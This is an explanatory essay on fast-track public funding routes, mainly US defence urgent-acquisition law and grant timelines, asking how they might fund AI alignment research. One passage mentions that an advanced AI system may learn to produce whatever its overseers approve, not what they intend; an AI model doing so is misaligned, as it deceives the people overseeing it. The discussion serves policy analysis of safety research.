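# Fast-track public funding for urgent problems without a known solution, and its use for AI safety research

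## Urgent problems with and without a known solution

A fast-track pathway is a legal or administrative route that gets public money to a project faster than the ordinary budget, procurement or grant process. Governments have opened such routes for troops in combat, for epidemics and for parts of scientific research. Officials generally give up some of the checks that protect public money in order to get something useful in time. This works best when somebody already knows what would fix the problem. Research on the safety of advanced AI fits less well, because many of the people who do it think it is urgent but none of them has a proven remedy. Whether methods for buying trucks and vaccines quickly can help this research depends on what the time in the ordinary process is used for, and on what kind of problem the money is meant to solve.

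### Why ordinary public money is slow

Most of the delay comes from steps that officials added for good reasons. The US Department of Defense, for example, uses a budget system called PPBE (planning, programming, budgeting and execution), which dates from 1961. Planners write guidance on priorities, each military service or agency turns it into a five-year spending plan, and budget staff convert the first year of that plan into a request to Congress. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), the cycle for a given year typically begins more than two years before anyone spends the money.

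The budget request is due in February for the year that starts on 1 October, so a threat that appears in March is too late to be included. Unless Congress or the department moves money from something else, funding for a response must wait for the following year's budget, which begins about nineteen months after the threat appears.

Congress is often late as well, and the government then runs on a stopgap budget called a continuing resolution, which generally forbids new activities. The *Final Report* (2024) of the Commission on PPBE Reform, a bipartisan body set up by Congress, describes managers who typically go a quarter of the year or longer without knowing their final budget. They must then commit their operating funds before the year ends or lose them, which can lead to a rush to spend. The Commission still saw merit in the system, because it makes leaders look at costs several years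 out and gives many parties a hearing, although hearing them all accounts for some of the slowness.

Research inside the department follows a similar schedule. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that under defence budget policy, laboratories plan projects up to two years in advance. Congress lets laboratory directors start some work outside that process.

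Before a contractor can build a new weapon, officials also write a requirement, a statement of what it must do. The Joint Staff long reviewed requirements that concerned several military services, and its guidance allowed a notional 103 days for each document. GAO found no evidence behind that figure and no reliable data for checking how long the reviews took. In November 2025 the Secretary of Defense ordered the whole review system abolished. GAO judged in *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) that it was too soon to see results.

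Companies then bid, a step that is fairly quick on the usual measure despite its bad reputation. Federal News Network, citing the auditors' figures, reported that the median time from asking for offers to awarding a defence contract fell from 41 days in 2019 to 32 days in 2022. However, GAO's *Defense Contracts* (2024), which covers contracts and orders above $250,000, reports that the median for those above $50 million rose by 70 days over the same four years. Even so, a reform that only speeds up the choice among bidders saves weeks or months on a major weapon that takes a decade.

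### One weapon, one grant

A decade may be too low an estimate. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) covers 75 major defence programmes. The 43 that had reached a first usable capability, meaning that some units had the system and could operate and maintain it, took an average of 132 months (eleven years) from programme start. Another 17 had not yet reached that point and were expected to take 149 months on average. The remaining 15 had no date or a classified one. GAO expects the average to rise because several programmes have postponed tests and reviews on which delivery depends without changing the delivery date. These are the department's most expensive purchases, so the average does not apply to routine ones.

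Waiting for approval takes up some of the eleven years, but the count begins only when the programme starts, and much of the time after that goes to engineering. GAO lists immature technology, software faults and poor test results among the causes of delay. The department makes these problems worse by settling the requirement, cost and schedule at the start and then judging the builders against them, even if the threat or the technology has since changed. GAO calls this approach linear development.

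The Space Force cancelled its replacement ground control system for GPS satellites in April 2026, after more than thirteen years and $7 billion, because it had lost confidence that the system could deliver enough in time. The companies that GAO cites as a contrast review the case for a product at least every six months, and hold back the largest sums until they have validated the design of a minimum version.

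A research grant starts sooner but still takes months. At the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which fund much of American medical research, staff refer an application for review in the first month after submission. Review takes place in months two to eight, with one stage run mainly by scientists from outside the government and another by an advisory council. Awards go out in months seven to ten, according to NIH's *Grants Process Overview*.

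One of its institutes, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), gives a wider range in *Timelines & Due Dates*. Applicants who succeed on the first try usually wait 8 to 20 months from the due date. The full council meets about seven months after the due date, according to NIAID's *Timeline for Assignment, Review, and Council*, although a few members can clear qualifying applications at about five months.

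After the council recommends an application, staff still have to work out what funds remain for the year (NIH, 2026). They also check for financial conflicts of interest and overlap with other grants, confirm that the project meets the rules on human participants and animals, and weigh it against the rest of the portfolio. The institute's director then decides whether to fund it. Unsuccessful applicants generally get an automated message about 14 months after the council date. Including the seven months before the council, a formal rejection can take 21 months to arrive, which is presumably why NIAID suggests that some applicants start revising rather than wait.

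The eleven years run until soldiers can use the weapon, while the eight to twenty months run only until researchers have permission to begin work that may find nothing. Faster approval can greatly shorten the wait for a grant, but it can do much less to shorten the years of building and testing unless most of that work is already done.

### Three classes of problem

That last condition is a better way to sort urgent problems than their subject. Some have a known solution, meaning that a remedy already works somewhere and a funder only has to buy, adapt or deliver it. When roadside bombs were killing American troops in Iraq, manufacturers already knew how to build armoured vehicles with hulls that deflect a blast from below, and the troops needed thousands of them quickly. In such a case, the funder has to get a contract signed within the month and arrange factory space, shipping and spare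 parts. The work can still go wrong in many ways, but everyone involved knows what a solution looks like.

Other problems have plausible candidate solutions, none yet proven, and an agreed test for finding out which ones work. Early in 2020, scientists had several credible designs for a COVID-19 vaccine but no proof that any of them worked. They knew they could test a design by giving some volunteers the vaccine and others a placebo, then counting who fell ill. The funder's job in such cases is to pay for several designs at once, expecting some to fail, and use the trial results to select among them. Testing does not guarantee a solution (decades of trials have yet to produce a licensed HIV vaccine), but it lets people recognise failure and stop paying for it.

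A problem has no known solution when no remedy is proven and there is either no plausible candidate or no agreed test. Alignment research, the effort to make AI systems reliably act as their developers and users intend, has such a problem at its centre, which is how to align systems more capable than the people who oversee them. Researchers have ideas for doing this but no agreed way to show that one has worked. Overseers who cannot check a system's work themselves will struggle to tell whether it does what they intend or has learned to produce whatever they approve. Good behaviour on a test that the overseers do understand is some evidence, but researchers disagree about how far it carries over to harder tasks.

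When an urgent problem has no known solution, a funder needs both discovery and a way to recognise success. It is easy to budget only for discovery, which produces ideas but no way to tell good ones from bad.

These classes describe what people know at a given time, so a problem can change class, and a large problem can have parts in different classes. Getting the class wrong is expensive. The US Army seems to have bought a candidate as if it were a known solution with its augmented-reality headset for close combat, and buying it faster would not have helped. The army has gone through three versions since 2018. It received nearly 10,000 units of the first two, which GAO says fell short of what soldiers needed and are going into storage, though some may be used for testing.

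### Maturity, payment and handover

Technology maturity means how far people have shown a technology to work outside the laboratory. US agencies often score it as a technology readiness level from 1 to 9. At level 1, somebody has observed the basic principle. At level 4, the main parts work together on a laboratory bench. At level 7, a prototype works in realistic operating conditions, and at level 9, the finished system has worked in actual use. GAO considers a technology mature at level 7, but accepts level 6 for satellites because a realistic test would have to take place in space.

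The scale gives some evidence on when fast routes work. The Middle Tier of Acquisition is a US defence pathway meant to prototype or field a capability within five years. GAO found that 18 of 40 programmes entered it between 2018 and 2025 with technologies at level 6 or below, some as low as 3 or 4. Many of the 18 then struggled to finish developing those technologies in time. Eleven programmes started without identifying which technologies they depended on. One of these, an infantry fighting vehicle, took seven years to identify them.

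The auditors' counter-example is the F-15EX fighter, which entered the pathway with its critical technologies at level 7 or higher and reached full-rate production within five years. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of mature technology, because the F-15EX is a new version of an aircraft that first flew in 1972 and would probably have been an easy programme on any pathway. Either way, the example suggests that projects on a fast route tend to finish on time when their technology already nearly works.

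Readiness levels record how realistic a demonstration has been, so they depend on agreement about what a successful demonstration is. An engine at level 7, for example, has produced measurable thrust in something like service conditions. Nobody has agreed on an equivalent measure for methods of aligning AI systems beyond human oversight, so a readiness level assigned to such a method would reflect somebody's confidence in it rather than a demonstrated result.

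The same difficulty affects how a funder can pay. Push funding, such as a grant or a development contract, pays for research effort in advance. If the work fails, the funder loses the money. Pull funding pays for a result once somebody delivers it, through a prize or a promise to buy, for example. This shifts the risk of failure to the developer, who also has to finance the work in the meantime.

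Pull funding appeals to a government that does not know which approach will succeed, because it does not have to choose one. But the two sides must agree beforehand on what counts as delivery. This is easy for armoured vehicles, and a trial can settle it for vaccines. Without an agreed test, nobody can write the payment clause, and the funder must rely mostly on push funding. Even a simple clause can miss its purpose. The F-35 fighter programme paid its contractors hundreds of millions of dollars in fees meant to improve punctuality, but GAO noted that the terms let the contractor deliver an aircraft up to 60 days late and still collect part of the fee. With push funding, officials come to measure success by money spent, a problem GAO sees throughout defence development.

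However a project is funded, an organisation that will pay for the resulting prototype or finding and use it has to take it over. This handover is called transition. In defence, the recipient is typically a purchasing programme or troops in the field. GAO reviewed Pentagon schemes that help with transition, which committed about $7.9 billion over three years, and found that they mostly take fairly mature technologies.

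The handover is often from one organisation to another. In 2018 the department split research and purchasing between two offices, partly to give the researchers freedom to fail. GAO's *Defense Research and Engineering* (2026) found that the research office has limited influence over the budgets of the military services, the likely customers for what it develops. A prototype can therefore work as promised and still have no buyer.

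Companies that get as far as selling a product face a later version of the same problem. Many defence technology firms now reach production, but far fewer win a place in the Pentagon's five-year budget plan. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, calls this the "second valley of death" (CNAS, 2026). A team using the fast route may build a prototype in a year and then wait for a budget cycle that began before the prototype existed.

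A fast-track pathway must cover more than awarding money. The US military's route for urgent needs aims to field a capability in less than two years, and work begins once officials have accepted a need as urgent. *Urgent Capability Acquisition*, a guide from DAU, the Pentagon's training university, describes the stages that follow. In pre-development, staff compare courses of action and choose one or more, ideally within weeks. In development, a team builds and assesses the capability, and an official decides which faults the team must fix and which risks the users can accept. In production and deployment, users receive the capability, along with training and spares. Officials then decide the capability's future, which the guide calls a disposition decision. During operations and support, the capability is kept working for as long as officials retain it.

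## Who may use a fast route, and which problems the rules admit

The US military can use its urgent route only after an official has accepted a need as urgent. A senior staff officer can do this for most needs, but the strongest powers, such as setting aside purchasing laws, require the signature of the Secretary of Defense or the deputy secretary. A solution must also already exist, so even the most urgent threat does not qualify if nobody yet knows how to stop it.

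### Who can declare a need urgent

Most urgent needs start with a commander in the field. Under the Pentagon's instruction for the urgent pathway, on which the DAU guide draws, the Joint Staff validates any need that concerns several services. An office called the Joint Rapid Acquisition Cell then assigns the need to a service or agency, which must immediately appoint a programme manager. Each service validates the needs that concern it alone. In the Air Force, a deputy chief of staff does this.

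The pathway is open to anything that can reach troops in under two years, with limits of $525 million for development and $3.065 billion for purchases, in 2020 dollars. Its users write fewer documents and go through fewer reviews than usual, but they must still follow the ordinary laws on contracts and spending.

Only the Secretary or deputy secretary can decide to bypass those laws, and the decision must be in writing and cannot be delegated. Section 3601 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Procedures for urgent acquisition and deployment of capabilities*, gives them this power. A 2004 forerunner covered only equipment to fix a shortcoming that had already led to troops' deaths. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Secretary, argued in *Fulfillment of Urgent Operational Needs* (2009) that this was too narrow.

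Under current law, the Secretary can act if the lack of a capability has caused combat casualties or is likely to. The Secretary can also act if the lack affects an ongoing or expected operation and could cause deaths or make a critical mission fail. Neither case requires that anyone has already died, so Congress has largely addressed the Board's complaint.

A separate clause covers offensive and defensive cyber capabilities. It has the widest list of harms, which includes destroyed property and economic damage as well as deaths and failed missions. Harm that has already happened counts only if a cyber attack caused it. The law defines a cyber attack as a deliberate action, so an outage caused by a botched software update would not qualify. The wording on likely future harm does not mention an attack, so officials could perhaps use it for a dangerous software fault that nobody had exploited,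 as long as they were buying a cyber capability.

Two smaller authorities follow the same pattern. Until September 2028, the heads of the military's combatant commands can ask for simplified purchasing in emergencies, including recovery from a cyber attack. This applies to contracts of up to $750,000 at home or $1.5 million abroad. Special Operations Command, which runs its own purchasing, can spend up to $50 million a year on urgent items that are already in development or on sale.

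The law provides for researchers and companies to propose capabilities that would meet a need, but only after a commander or the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff has communicated that need. A scientist who foresees a threat that no commander has faced must first persuade one of these officers to communicate a need for protection against it.

The Joint Staff's role in this is unsettled. The annual defence act of December 2025 ended the power of the Joint Staff's senior council to validate the services' requirements and required the council to identify and rank joint operational problems instead, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *FY26 NDAA Executive Summary*. In the same month, the Air Force reissued the urgent-needs instruction with the department's 2019 text unchanged. The instruction therefore still routes joint urgent needs through the review system that the Secretary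 had already ordered abolished, and it will presumably have to be rewritten.

### What the declaration unlocks

After making the decision, the Secretary puts a senior official in charge, with the goal of awarding a contract within 15 days. The law sets no penalty for missing that goal. The median defence contract in 2022 took 32 days from the call for offers to the award, so a 15-day award would typically save a little over two weeks. Skipping the steps that normally come before the call for offers saves much more time.

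The official can do this by waiving any law or regulation that would unnecessarily delay the purchase, after recording the reason in writing. The waivers can cover rules on setting the requirement, developing and testing the capability, producing and supporting it, and choosing a supplier, so the official can skip a competition. The official cannot waive section 3601 itself, any law that imposes civil or criminal penalties, such as the ban on bribery, or the laws on the proper spending of money that Congress has appropriated.

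The Secretary can use almost any of the department's available funds after finding in writing that this is necessary to deal with the problem in time. The main restrictions are a two-year limit on paying for upkeep and a yearly cap on each kind of decision.

| Reason for the decision | Yearly cap | Notice to Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Combat casualties, actual or likely | $200 million | Within 15 days after the decision |
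| Danger to a current or expected operation | $200 million | At least 10 days before the decision takes effect |
| Cyber capability | $200 million | Within 15 days after the decision |
| Immediate start of a Middle Tier project | $50 million | Within 10 days after using the money |

Each notice identifies the capability, the expected cost and the source of the money. It also replaces the separate notification that Congress normally requires for a new start (a programme Congress has not specifically authorised or funded). In most cases, the Secretary can therefore begin work that is not in the budget and tell Congress afterwards.

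The caps are low compared with past wartime spending on urgent needs. Between 2005 and May 2009, the department put more than $50 billion into joint urgent needs, according to the Defense Science Board. Over 70 per cent went to two programmes against roadside bombs, one for armoured vehicles and one for other countermeasures. At today's combined limit of $650 million a year, spending $50 billion would take more than 75 years. Section 3601 can pay for the start of a large response, but Congress has to fund the rest, as it did in Iraq through special accounts.

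Every witness told the Board that the main obstacle was a lack of flexible money. The Board proposed a permanent fund of about 0.5 per cent of the defence budget, capped at roughly $3 billion a year. The money would not expire and could pay for new tactics as well as equipment. In the same wars, Britain's Treasury reserve paid for most of what British forces bought as urgent operational requirements, so a new armoured vehicle did not have to displace something else in the defence budget. The Ministry of Defence generally had to find its own money if it wanted to keep the equipment after the operation ended.

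The American limits appear to be current. A copy of the U.S. Code checked for updates in February 2026 lists no amendment to section 3601 after December 2024. However, the defence act of December 2025 changed purchasing law extensively. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) reports that one section of the act amends or repeals 86 provisions of earlier defence acts.

### The entry test

Urgency alone does not qualify a capability for these procedures. On the basic route, it must meet four conditions:

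- Troops can have it within two to 24 months.
- It needs no substantial development effort.
- It uses technologies that are proven and available.
- A fixed-price contract is an appropriate way to buy it.

The condition about contracts also tests how well people understand the solution. Under a fixed-price contract, the supplier sets a price in advance and pays for any overrun. A sensible company will accept those terms for a truck it has built before, but it will refuse or add an enormous margin if nobody can tell how much work the job will take.

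Armoured vehicles for Iraq would have met all four conditions. A vaccine design at the start of a pandemic would probably fail at least two, because it needs substantial development and nobody has yet proved that it works. A problem with no known solution fails all four, because without a product nobody can set a delivery date or a price.

The Secretary can make exceptions to the four conditions, and the law does not limit those exceptions. Congress also created two other ways to qualify. One covers replacements for American weapons given to an ally or partner under attack, which are known solutions by definition. The other covers anything the department can develop or buy through the Middle Tier of Acquisition, which has a much looser standard of maturity.

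The rules offer some help with problems that nobody can solve quickly. If the needed capability would take too long, the official in charge must have an interim solution deployed. Under the Pentagon's instruction, the services must likewise consider partial remedies when the full one would take more than two years, and they may start work on the full one at the same time. In Iraq, units changed their tactics and bought radios and armour panels locally before better equipment arrived. Interim remedies can save lives while work on the full one continues, but these rules help only if somebody knows of such a remedy.

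### Why the Board insisted on proven technology

The entry test closely follows the Defense Science Board's advice. By 2009, commanders in Iraq and Afghanistan had submitted more than 7,000 statements of urgent need, and the Pentagon had set up over 20 offices, funds and task forces to deal with them. The Board found that these needs could not all go through one process and called for triage.

In about 6,400 of its 6,700 statements, the Army asked for more of something it already owned. For example, artillery units on infantry duty needed infantry equipment, and soldiers who had become guards needed sidearms. The Board wanted to send such requests to the supply system. A rapid process would handle needs that proven technology could meet within two to 24 months, and a "75 percent solution" would be acceptable. Anything that needed real development would go through the ordinary, deliberate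 process.

The dividing line was a technology readiness level above 6, roughly a prototype that works in realistic conditions. The Board recommended giving any need below that line to the department's research organisations as a high priority. It feared that attempting new development on an urgent timetable would cause delays and might still leave troops without what they needed.

The Board's own figures only partly support this. Urgent solutions in the Army typically took three to six months when they used commercial products or existing systems, and 12 to 18 months when they used new technologies. Maturity clearly helped, but 12 to 18 months is still within the two-year window. The Army's list of solutions that had required significant research and development included jammers, biometric systems and defences against rockets and mortars, so a rule that admitted only finished technology would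 have excluded some of the war's useful equipment.

This evidence is weaker than it looks in both directions. The list contains solutions that were delivered, and the department kept poor records of outcomes, so we can't tell how many attempts at new technology failed. The times for individual services are also weak evidence, because the Air Force supplied data on only three needs, the Marine Corps on 16 and the Navy on 20. The Marine Corps took a median of 103 days to write up a need, 90 to validate it and 142 to deliver a first usable capability. For joint needs, the medians for the same steps were 58, 38 and 341 days. Faster validation would have helped the marines a good deal, but most of the wait for joint solutions came after approval.

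Officials rejected only five of the 288 candidate joint needs submitted between 2005 and May 2009. Three of those were really requests for troops, so at most two were rejected because the technology was infeasible. It seems hardly anyone was asking for things that nobody could build. Many of the statements already proposed a solution, sometimes specifying a brand or an exact number of vehicles. Commanders who cannot think of a remedy may never submit a request, in which case the main barrier to unsolved problems comes before any official applies the entry test.

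The Board also wanted a new agency to run the rapid process, arguing that people the department rewards for following complex procedures will not support colleagues who bypass them. The current instruction leaves this work with the services, and the Joint Rapid Acquisition Cell oversees it.

### A year of development for an emerging threat

In December 2023, Congress created a route that less mature work can use. Section 229 of that year's defence act lets the head of a military department, such as the Secretary of the Army, start urgent development for up to one year. The work must either respond to an emerging threat that a service has identified or exploit a new technology that meets a service's need. Neither purpose requires a casualty or a planned operation, and section 229 does not explicitly require proven technology.

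The Secretary of Defense must approve each case, based on a written determination. In it, the department's head must show a compelling need to begin at once and explain why waiting for the next budget request would harm national defence. The head must also identify money in the current year and where the work will go afterwards. Congress gets notice within 15 days of the approval.

This is meant to address the budget delay. The money can come from any of the service's procurement or research funds for the year, up to $100 million a year across the Department of Defense. That is very little for weapons programmes, but it would pay for ten projects of $10 million each, a reasonable sum for finding out whether an idea deserves more. The service can also waive most of the rules that section 3601 lets officials waive. One exception is the chapter of defence law on planning and soliciting contracts,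 which includes the general duty to hold a competition.

The most restrictive condition concerns the project's handover. Before starting, the service must identify a suitable acquisition pathway and programmed funding that will take over the project within two years. The handover is due within one year. The service can extend that deadline once, by another year, but must give Congress 30 days' notice of the extension and justify it.

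Congress had a good reason to ask services to name an eventual buyer, because a prototype can work and still not have one, as the gap between the Pentagon's research and purchasing offices shows. But a service can name the buyer only if it has a fair idea of what it will be buying. A new way to jam a new kind of drone would clearly belong in an existing air-defence programme. If a service does not yet know whether the answer will be a sensor, software or a change in tactics, it can name a plausible programme and hope it fits, or it can choose not to use section 229.

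The section also has few provisions for failure. Any project begun under it "shall transition" to a pathway or a new budget line. The wider urgent-needs procedures allow a capability to be ended, so a service could presumably stop a project that was making no progress. Still, a research funder would expect many one-year projects to end with nothing to hand over and would not treat that as a breach of the rules.

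Of the three classes of problem, section 229 suits the one where a threat has candidate solutions and a quick way to test them. A year is long enough to build two devices and see which one works, but it is a short time to discover what to build. The provision appears to have survived the changes of December 2025, since a copy of the U.S. Code from May 2026 still includes it.

### Five years on the Middle Tier

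The Middle Tier of Acquisition gives developers much longer. Congress created it in the defence act for 2016 and moved it into the permanent code in December 2024. It has one path for fielding nearly finished systems and another for rapid prototyping, the relevant one for unproven technology. Software has a separate pathway.

A rapid prototyping programme must produce a working prototype within five years of its start, and only the Pentagon's top acquisition official can extend that deadline. The entry standard is vague. DAU's *Middle Tier of Acquisition (MTA) Rapid Prototyping* says the pathway is for capabilities with "a level of maturity" that allows this timetable. The technology doesn't have to be at a particular readiness level, and the guide mentions helping a technology mature faster as a legitimate use.

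To finish, a programme must produce a prototype that meets defined requirements in an operational setting and leaves behind something troops can use. Any military usefulness is enough, so a programme could fall well short of its sponsors' hopes and still count as complete.

This loose standard helps explain why 18 of the 40 programmes GAO counted began with immature technologies. Nine that began with several such technologies have made limited progress in maturing them, and some programmes have ended without producing a capability that could be fielded. Seven of the eight programmes examined that are still on the pathway have technologies that need more development.

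The eight programmes behind the seven-in-eight figure may not be typical, because they are a minority of the 23 most expensive Middle Tier programmes the department has under way, which have planned spending of at least $49 billion. If GAO looked at the eight because they had started with immature technologies, the figure shows how rarely such technologies mature on the pathway, but not how common they are. The 18-in-40 figure is a better measure of what the rules let in, although it also describes large programmes more than small ones.

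Some delays came at least partly from problems that proven technology would not have prevented. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to 'struggle' with key weapons development timelines* reported that all 13 Space Force programmes in the assessment slipped during 2025, many because of trouble with the supply of components. The Army's second battery of long-range hypersonic missiles is at least six months late, partly because the work standards for building the missile were missing or unclear. Programmes with immature technology are probably also more ambitious, and might have run late on any pathway.

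A fixed deadline can leave a difficult project little room for failed tests, as it has with the Air Force's hypersonic cruise missile. The service cut the planned flight tests from seven to five, and programme officials told GAO that the schedule still had "effectively zero margin". One serious test failure would probably make it impossible to complete the remaining tests within five years. The officials consider at least three flights critical to deciding whether to start buying the missile in fiscal year 2027.

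Such a deadline is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's own advice on prototypes, which DAU reproduces on the same page. The department's prototyping handbook defines success as producing the information needed for a decision, even if the prototype does not work. By that definition, a test that reveals a fatal flaw in year two is a success. The Middle Tier's rules, however, call for a usable capability at the end, so a team that has learned its design is wrong has a strong reason to keep going and deliver something.

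### Maturing the technology first

GAO recommends that the department admit programmes to rapid pathways only if their technologies are mature, or else develop the immature technologies separately. GAO found that existing policy does not clearly require either. The department has agreed to the recommendation but had not acted on it when GAO published its assessment in July 2026. The November 2025 Acquisition Transformation Strategy is meant to speed up delivery. Earlier reforms had the same aim, but GAO considers that the department struggled to carry them out.

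The remedy makes sense for a system with many parts. A vehicle might need an existing engine, armour and radios, plus a new sensor that does not work yet. The army can give troops the vehicle with an older sensor and add the new one when it is ready. GAO calls the first version a minimum viable product. The unfinished sensor no longer delays the rest of the vehicle, and if it never works, the army still has a vehicle.

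This approach fails when the product depends entirely on the immature technology. The Army is developing a new short-range interceptor to replace the Stinger, the missile that soldiers now use against low-flying aircraft, and none of its critical technologies is fully mature. An interceptor that can't find and hit its target is useless, so there is no simpler version to deliver in the meantime. For a project like this, developing the technology separately means leaving the fast pathway until the technology is mature.

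GAO had earlier found that rising by even one readiness level can take several years, and that it gets harder as a technology approaches maturity, according to Breaking Defense. If each level took two years, a technology at level 5 would need four years to reach level 7, and only then could a five-year programme begin. The department would record the system as on time even though troops might have waited nine years for it, so the remedy would improve the pathway's record without delivering the capability any sooner.

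That does not make it better to admit immature projects. A place on the Middle Tier does not speed up the physics or engineering a project still needs, and the limited progress of nine programmes suggests that a five-year deadline is a poor substitute for research. Admitting a project early also commits money to a particular design before anyone knows whether it can work. A small research project is easier to abandon than a weapons programme with a contractor, a production plan and supporters in Congress.

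A maturity rule would also make the maturity scores matter more. In the interceptor programme, the two contractors rated some technologies as more mature than the programme office did. Officials were not certain why, but thought the contractors might have read the definitions more loosely. If programmes needed a high score to enter a fast pathway, every bidder would have a reason to do the same, so the department would need assessors who gain nothing from a programme's admission.

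The remedy therefore protects the speed of the fast pathway and probably saves money, but it does not settle how quickly the separate research can start. If that research must go through the normal budget, with laboratories planning up to two years ahead, work on a hard threat gets the slowest funding at the stage when people know least about the threat. The Defense Science Board's plan had the same gap. The board wanted research organisations to give unsolved needs high priority, but the $3 billion fund it proposed was for the rapid process, which would accept only proven technology.

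Section 229, with $100 million a year for one-year projects, comes closest to filling the gap. Other transaction agreements, which are exempt from most standard purchasing rules, can speed up contracting with a developer once funding is available. A service could use the two together to test a promising device within months. But if a threat needs three years of research before anybody can name a likely buyer, section 229 projects are too short, and GAO's remedy would rule out using the Middle Tier until the research had succeeded.

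## Asking for solutions without specifying them

A commander who asks for a particular brand of equipment saves time if it is the right one. When nobody knows the best remedy, the funder has to describe the problem so that others can propose one. It can still specify a product, invite any useful idea, or name a result and pay whoever achieves it. This choice largely determines who loses money if the solution is wrong.

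A funder that specifies the product carries the risk that it will be no use against the threat, because a supplier that builds exactly what the contract describes has earned its payment either way. The U.S. Code's *Preference for commercial products and commercial services* reduces this risk a little by requiring defence agencies, as far as practicable, to state what they need in terms such as function or performance. An army might ask for a vehicle whose crew can survive a blast of a given size and let the manufacturer choose the shape of the hull, but the army has still decided that the solution is a vehicle.

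An invitation to propose any useful idea spreads the risk. Companies decide what to offer and lose the time they spent on it if nobody wants it, while the funder loses one small award on each idea that fails. But the funder has to read every proposal, and it may receive none for the problem it most wants solved.

Pull funding pays for results, so the developer bears most of the risk. The funder still risks describing the wrong result, because it must pay for anything that fits the description.

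### Two kinds of competition in the US Air Force

The US Air Force has run specified and open competitions side by side through the Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) programme, which Congress created in 1982 to support small technology firms. A small Phase 1 award pays for a proof of concept, and a larger Phase 2 award pays for a prototype. To use the result, the military must sign a separate contract with money from outside the programme.

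The Air Force's ordinary competitions, which researchers call Conventional, ask for specific technologies, such as a conductive coating to replace the silver paint on advanced aircraft. In May 2018 the Air Force added an Open competition to each of its three yearly rounds. Firms could propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need. Winners had to show that their technology was feasible and look for an Air Force unit that might buy it. They received about $50,000 for three months' work, while Conventional winners received about $150,000 for nine months.

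*Opening Up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2025) compared the two. Its main sample is 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an SBIR award. Rathje works for the Air Force and Howell had an unpaid government post for the research, so they could see losing firms' scores, which the Air Force never publishes.

The study uses a regression discontinuity design, which compares firms that just won an award with firms that just missed one. Comparing all winners with all losers would be misleading, because better firms win more often and would probably have done better anyway. Three evaluators score each proposal independently, and the budget determines how far down the ranking the money goes. The last firm to win and the first to lose are usually very similar, and which of them gets the award is close to luck. If the narrow winners then do much better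 than the firms that just missed, the award is the likely reason.

The design would fail if evaluators could move a favoured firm above the cutoff. Howell and colleagues found no unusual cluster of firms just above it, and no jump at the cutoff in 11 characteristics that firms had before the decision. Their main estimates use all the ranked firms but give more weight to those near the cutoff. Using only the two firms on either side of each cutoff gave similar results.

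They followed the firms until January 2023, at least 37 months after the last award. The table shows how much winning changed the probability of each outcome, in percentage points.

| Later outcome | Average for all firms | Effect of an Open award | Effect of a Conventional award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence contract outside SBIR, above $50,000 | 16.6% | +11.4 | −8.6 (could be chance) |
| Venture capital investment | 9.2% | +11.8 | −0.6 (could be chance) |
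| Any patent | 11.2% | +8.9 | −8.7 (weak evidence) |
| Patent of above-median originality | 3.6% | +7.0 | −1.4 (could be chance) |
| More than one further SBIR award | 3.1% | −0.7 | +9.3 (weak evidence) |

An Open award therefore raised a firm's chance of a later defence contract by about two-thirds of the average chance, and its chance of venture funding by more than the average. The size of these effects is uncertain. The p-value for the contract estimate, 0.019, implies a 95 per cent range of roughly 2 to 21 percentage points, so the award probably helped, but perhaps only slightly.

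Conventional awards mainly led to more SBIR awards. Officials worry about "SBIR mills", firms that live on repeat grants and never sell the military anything it uses. The effect of winning on repeat awards appears large among first-time applicants, at three times the average, but much smaller when the study includes every proposal since 2003. Across all those proposals, winning raised the chance of repeat awards by 3.2 percentage points, against an average of 45.7 per cent.

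### Whether Open only drew better firms

Open applicants were more often from places such as Silicon Valley, and 9.7 per cent already had venture capital, compared with 2.3 per cent of Conventional applicants. Perhaps these firms could make good use of any government award, in which case the Air Force could have invited them to its ordinary competitions instead. Howell and colleagues tested this explanation in several ways.

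They first adjusted for each firm's age, size and type of technology, which changed the estimates very little. They then split the sample by age and size. The advantage of Open over Conventional in winning defence contracts was clearest among older firms and those with more than about five employees, so young start-ups do not explain it. But the advantage in venture funding came almost entirely from firms younger than about four years.

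The study also looked at 507 firms that had applied to a Conventional competition before applying to an Open one. Winning an Open award raised their chance of a defence contract by about 15 percentage points, after the same adjustments. The effect on venture funding was smaller and could have been due to chance. Since these firms had tried both routes, the contract result is good evidence that openness itself matters.

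Some Conventional topics were also broader than others. Winners in the broadest third did better on patents, relative to firms that just missed, than winners in the narrower topics. They also seemed to get more defence contracts, but that difference was not statistically significant after adjusting for the type of firm and technology. The measure of breadth is indirect because it uses the variety of proposals received, not the wording of the call, so a narrow call that confused its readers could count as broad.

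Under the paper's most cautious assumptions, unmeasured differences between firms could account for up to about half of Open's advantage in contracts and venture funding. The remaining effect would still be sizeable, but this uncertainty is a reason not to treat the 11.4-point figure as exact.

### What an open call can find

The study measures military adoption by whether the same firm later won a defence contract, for any technology. This makes sense for a programme meant to bring new suppliers into defence, but a contract does not show that the product worked or solved a problem. One firm that designs drone-launched rockets won a $50,000 Open award in July 2019 and a $4.9 million launch contract that September, which left very little time for a feasibility study to have led to the larger contract.

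The firms were also small, the awards were tiny by defence standards, and the Air Force was not responding to an urgent threat. The researchers measured outcomes over several years, whereas a commander with an urgent need wants something within two years.

The researchers think Open succeeded because it let firms show the Air Force technologies that it did not know existed, or had not realised it could use. Many of the firms were adapting something they were already developing for private customers, and the advantage in contracts was larger for firms outside the aerospace and defence industry. If so, somebody often had a solution or a promising candidate already, and the Air Force was badly informed. When nobody has a good candidate, an open call may still attract new ideas, but the study gives little reason to expect that one of them will work.

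A funder with an urgent problem also needs proposals that address it. The obvious compromise is to name the problem and leave the solution open. The Department of Energy's small-business awards offer some support for this. Their topics typically cover a whole area, such as underground energy technology, and Howell found in an earlier study that winning an award had strong positive effects. However, the programme also had more new entrants, so broad topics may not be the only reason for those effects.

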